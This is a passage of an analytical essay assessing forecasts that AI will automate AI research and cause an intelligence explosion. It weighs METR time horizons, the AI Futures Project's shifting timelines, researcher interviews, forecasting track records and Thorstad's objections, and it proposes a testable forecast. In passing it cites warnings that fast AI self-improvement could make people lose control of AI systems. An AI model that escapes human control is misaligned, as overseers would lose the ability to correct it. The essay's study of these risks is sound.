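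The Cambridge paper by Chan and colleagues says that some "tentative extrapolations" suggest AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Its more than 20 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki and Clark. The projection extends METR's finding that the time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, has doubled about every three months since 2024. To see how much depends on that pace, one can start from the figure of about 12 hours that Clark gives for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and count a month as 167 working hours.

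| If the time horizon doubles every | By June 2028 it reaches | In working time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7,700 hours | Almost 4 years |
| 4 months | 1,500 hours | 9 months |
| 5 months | 580 hours | 3.5 months |
| 7 months | 190 hours | 5 weeks |

The projection is therefore more cautious than the trend behind it, and would hold even if progress slowed considerably. Its weakness is that a time horizon usually refers to a success rate of 50 percent, and a company whose AI fails at half of its three-month projects hasn't automated them. METR also considers its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours, and three months of work is about 30 times as long.

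The paper's warning doesn't depend on that date. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of progress into months or less, and warn that it could happen too fast for society to adapt, make people lose control of AI systems, and let one company or state escape every check on its power. They calculate that if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed it down, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The calculation averages estimates of r, the returns to research, from three areas of AI. But the 90 percent ranges for these estimates are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would slow down instead. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty and say that nobody has yet worked out precisely what would count as an explosion.

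The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has the most carefully defined milestones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. The milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The comparison is odd, because a company would really be choosing between AI alone and AI with people, and mixed teams could still do better than AI alone for years after the milestone is reached. The group gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that its next milestone, AI that beats top experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work, will be reached before 2028.

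| Forecast | Event | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | AI that could build its successor without people | End of 2028 | At least 60 percent |
| OpenAI | A "true automated AI researcher" | March 2028 | None, a goal |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | AI automates research projects lasting months | Mid-2028 | None, "tentative" |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | "Likely" |
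| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | Somewhat below 50 percent |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at almost everything | Before 2028 | 35 to 65 percent |

Only the two forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 can be compared directly, and they differ less than the headlines suggest. None of the forecasts in the table is about an intelligence explosion itself. News reports tend to drop these distinctions. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports experts saying that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. Because they say only that it may, nothing that happens in 2027 could refute the claim.

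### How the targets for 2026 turned out

OpenAI says it met its target of building an AI research intern by September 2026. The company set the target, defined what counted as an intern and judged the result, so its claim is hard to dispute but is weak evidence. The intern also works under human direction, so it is less independent than the word "autonomous" in Lermen's summary implies.

Another forecast for 2026 may never be settled, even though it specified a date, a measure and a threshold. Clark reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it reasonable to expect AI to handle tasks of about 100 hours by the end of the year. The best models have since become too capable for METR's tasks to measure well, so METR can no longer say with any confidence whether a time horizon is 30 hours or 100.

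Clark also said that he did not expect AI research without people in 2026. With a few weeks left, he is right.

### Inside the companies and outside them

Forecasters' reasons are often more useful than their dates. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) recorded many of these reasons in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, held in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies and four used to work at one. Nine were at universities, three elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

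The interviewers asked whether and how AI would automate AI research, whether companies would release such systems or keep them to themselves, and what risks and regulations the interviewees had in mind. Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, though doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews.

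Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path: AI gets better at coding and then, step by step, at research. Those at universities more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. One PhD student argued that a few research ideas matter far more than all the rest, while models tend to learn what is typical. One professor, though, saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

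Both sides had explanations for the gap. Company researchers said they had seen one argument after another against further progress turn out to be false. They also talk about self-improvement at work, and their superiors encourage it. At universities, according to another PhD student, anyone who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies have reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors, and several people pointed out that the researchers who leave universities for the companies are the ones who believe in rapid progress.

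Events since then have favoured the companies' view on engineering, as AI has taken over most of the coding. The universities' main doubt, whether AI can produce ideas that open up a new direction, has held up better, because AI is still much worse at choosing problems than at solving them.

Field and colleagues found seven people by searching for papers with terms such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through recommendations and personal contacts, so the sample leans towards people who already took the subject seriously. Its 20 out of 25 can't be generalised to 80 percent of AI researchers. They also used an AI model, Claude, to sort the interviews into categories for their charts, which is another reason to treat the numbers with caution.

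Of the 20 people who said clearly what they expected companies to do with AI that can do AI research, half thought companies would keep it to themselves and only a fifth thought companies would release it. This affects every forecast in the table, because if that half is right, a forecast about the best AI system in the world could come true without any outsider knowing.

### Two track records

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI on questions with a clear answer. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022. Its superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on other subjects, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in the summer of 2025. Both groups also underestimated how fast scores on several benchmarks would rise.

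People who predicted the arrival of superhuman machines have tended to err in the opposite direction, expecting them too soon. The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and Good expected his ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Other predicted dates have not yet passed. The period Vinge predicted ends in 2030, and in 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, published a forecast of human-level AI centred on 2028.

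The second record is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the earlier predicted dates will have been wrong whether superhuman AI arrives in 2028 or never arrives. The failures do show that clever people can be confident about this and badly mistaken. The institute's record shows that benchmark scores rise faster than careful people expect, which is some reason to distrust a forecaster who sees no sign of anything unusual. But that record is limited too, because the tournament did not score predictions about what happens once AI does the research.

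The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a bold forecast detailed enough to grade, in April 2025. In its scenario, AI takes over coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events through the end of 2025. They estimated that measured progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised that to about 75 percent as more data came in. Progress was therefore slower than the boldest forecasters had predicted, though faster than the superforecasters had expected.

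The group's dates have travelled a long way in the meantime:

- Daniel Kokotajlo, its best-known member, had already moved his median for the intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028 when the scenario came out, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains. He kept 2027 in the scenario because it was still the single most likely year.
- In December 2025 a new model, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had.
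- In April 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had come forward again, from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August the dates moved slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50 percent chance before 2029.
- In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, all of them expected one in 2027.

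Forecasters should revise their dates as evidence arrives, and the group said in advance that it would revise in both directions. But its date moved several years later and then back within twelve months, so it has an error of several years, however precisely the group states it. The November surprise was also large by the group's own standards. They read METR's report as showing that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast, and even their most aggressive forecast, less than three months old, had given that less than a 4 percent chance by November.

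They then extended the new data in several ways. Depending on the method, they project a superhuman AI researcher in February 2027, the second half of 2027 or mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because at least two of the methods rely on data about Anthropic. One extends the company's chart of automation levels, the source of the rise from 1 to 26 percent. The other, which gives the February 2027 date, keeps only the runs of the group's model that match METR's estimate for Anthropic. If Anthropic is unusual, or METR has misjudged how much of the acceleration AI caused, several of the dates will change at once.

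### Objections to singularity talk

**The definitions shift.** The AI Futures Project's own forecasts have been about an intelligence explosion, then an automated coder, then a superhuman AI researcher. The latest change makes the forecast's move to earlier dates look smaller than it is, because a superhuman researcher is harder to build than an automated coder. The group therefore doesn't seem to be changing the event to avoid an awkward date, and readers can check this because it publishes its definitions. The milestones themselves may be hard to observe. The automated coder arrives when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give up AI for coding, and no company is going to make that choice just to test a forecast.

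**AI companies can profit when investors believe their predictions that AI will soon transform the world.** The Future of Life Institute grants this, but replies that researchers outside the companies say much the same, including Hinton and Bengio, who both thought superintelligence could come in as little as five years. Not all incentives favor such predictions, either. A professor can lose standing by taking the subject seriously, and Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration although its rivals were announcing one. However, while outsiders may have independent motives, they get much of their evidence from the companies. The Cambridge paper takes its figures on automation from Anthropic and OpenAI, and METR saw only what Anthropic showed it.

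**The curves have no mechanism behind them.** Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) partly concede this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. For a while they used METR's time horizons to predict when the automated coder would arrive, although they did not know what time horizon it would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. The predicted date therefore depends heavily on a personal judgment about that requirement. In April Kokotajlo lowered it from three-year tasks to one-year tasks because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removed about 1.6 doublings, which at four months per doubling brought the date forward by about six months.

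Such guesses can be hard to notice in elaborate models. A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* objected that half the inputs to one of its main estimates came from guesses by five employees of AI companies, and worried that the formal presentation would make the result seem more certain than it is.

Still, extending the time-horizon curve has worked better than its critics expected, and its errors have been underestimates. By Clark's figures, the best model at the end of 2024 had a time horizon of about 40 minutes. METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, predicted a little over two hours a year later. The actual figure was about six hours. The feedback loop offers a mechanism for continued growth, but the curve rose steeply before AI was contributing much to research. The loop therefore can't have driven the curve so far, and the curve is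 little evidence of how strong the loop will be.

**The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the singularity hypothesis assumes too much growth.** In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he defines the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. This requires growth that keeps accelerating for a long time, which he doubts for several reasons: ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up the whole process, hardware runs into physical limits, and exponentially more computing power has often produced only steady improvement, as in chess ratings. He also argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that its leading philosophical defenders, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, do not supply it.

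Thorstad is right that the burden of proof falls on those who predict an explosion. Lermen, who thinks automated research would lead to rapid exponential progress, uses a model that assumes AI can overcome such bottlenecks. But some of Thorstad's reasons are weaker against a more modest claim. Estimates of r already include the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Whether steady gains in chess ratings look disappointing depends on the choice of scale, as Ord's example showed. And an explosion need not go on for long. With the Cambridge paper's central figures, progress becomes ten times as fast after software efficiency has doubled eight or nine times, whereas the rough limit for software, a trillionfold gain, is about 40 doublings away. Nobody has answered Thorstad's argument about slow steps. Chan and colleagues say they have no direct evidence on how far processes such as long training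 runs would hold AI back.

### Why new evidence changes so few minds

Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants who expected fast progress and those who expected slow progress could each explain away evidence that seemed to count against their view. This can happen without stubbornness, because both views are about what comes after the present stage and allow for almost anything during it. For example, if no bottleneck has appeared, there may be none, or AI may not yet have reached the tasks where a bottleneck would start to matter.

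An observation helps decide between two camps of forecasters only if they gave it different probabilities beforehand. Suppose the fast camp had given a 95 percent chance that AI would write most of the code at leading companies by now, and the slow camp had given 90 percent. A reader who started with 50 percent confidence in each camp should raise their confidence in the fast camp only to 51 percent after seeing it happen. If the fast camp had given some other result a 70 percent chance and the slow camp 10 percent, the same reader's confidence in the fast camp should rise to 88 percent if it happened and fall to 25 percent if it didn't.

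So the camps need to look for results on which they disagree, and to write down their numbers first. Here is one such forecast:

> During 2028, at least one of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI will cut by a factor of nine or more the computing power it needs to train a model as good as its best model of 1 January 2028.

The date is the end of 2028. The measure is the computing power needed for a fixed result. It doesn't depend on any capability scale and, unlike METR's time horizon, won't run out of tasks within a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that software efficiency now triples every year, so the threshold is a ninefold gain in one year, equal to two years of progress at that rate.

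The forecast also needs a judge and a rule for missing data. An outside evaluator could choose a private set of tests to define "as good as", inspect the companies' records, and announce the result by 30 June 2029. If no company gives the evaluator access, the forecast is void and neither camp may count it as a win. The fast camp should also agree in advance not to dismiss a "no" because of a chip shortage, and the slow camp should agree not to dismiss a "yes" on the grounds that software efficiency was always the easy part.

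Field and colleagues interviewed a forecasting researcher who said that the more concrete any threshold of this sort gets, the less closely it matches the explosion people are worried about. A ninefold gain in 2028 would show that the pace of software progress had doubled, but the company might have achieved this by hiring more people and buying more chips for experiments. The evaluator should therefore report how much the company's staff and its stock of those chips had grown. A second forecast, for a 27-fold gain in 2029, would test whether the pace was still rising.
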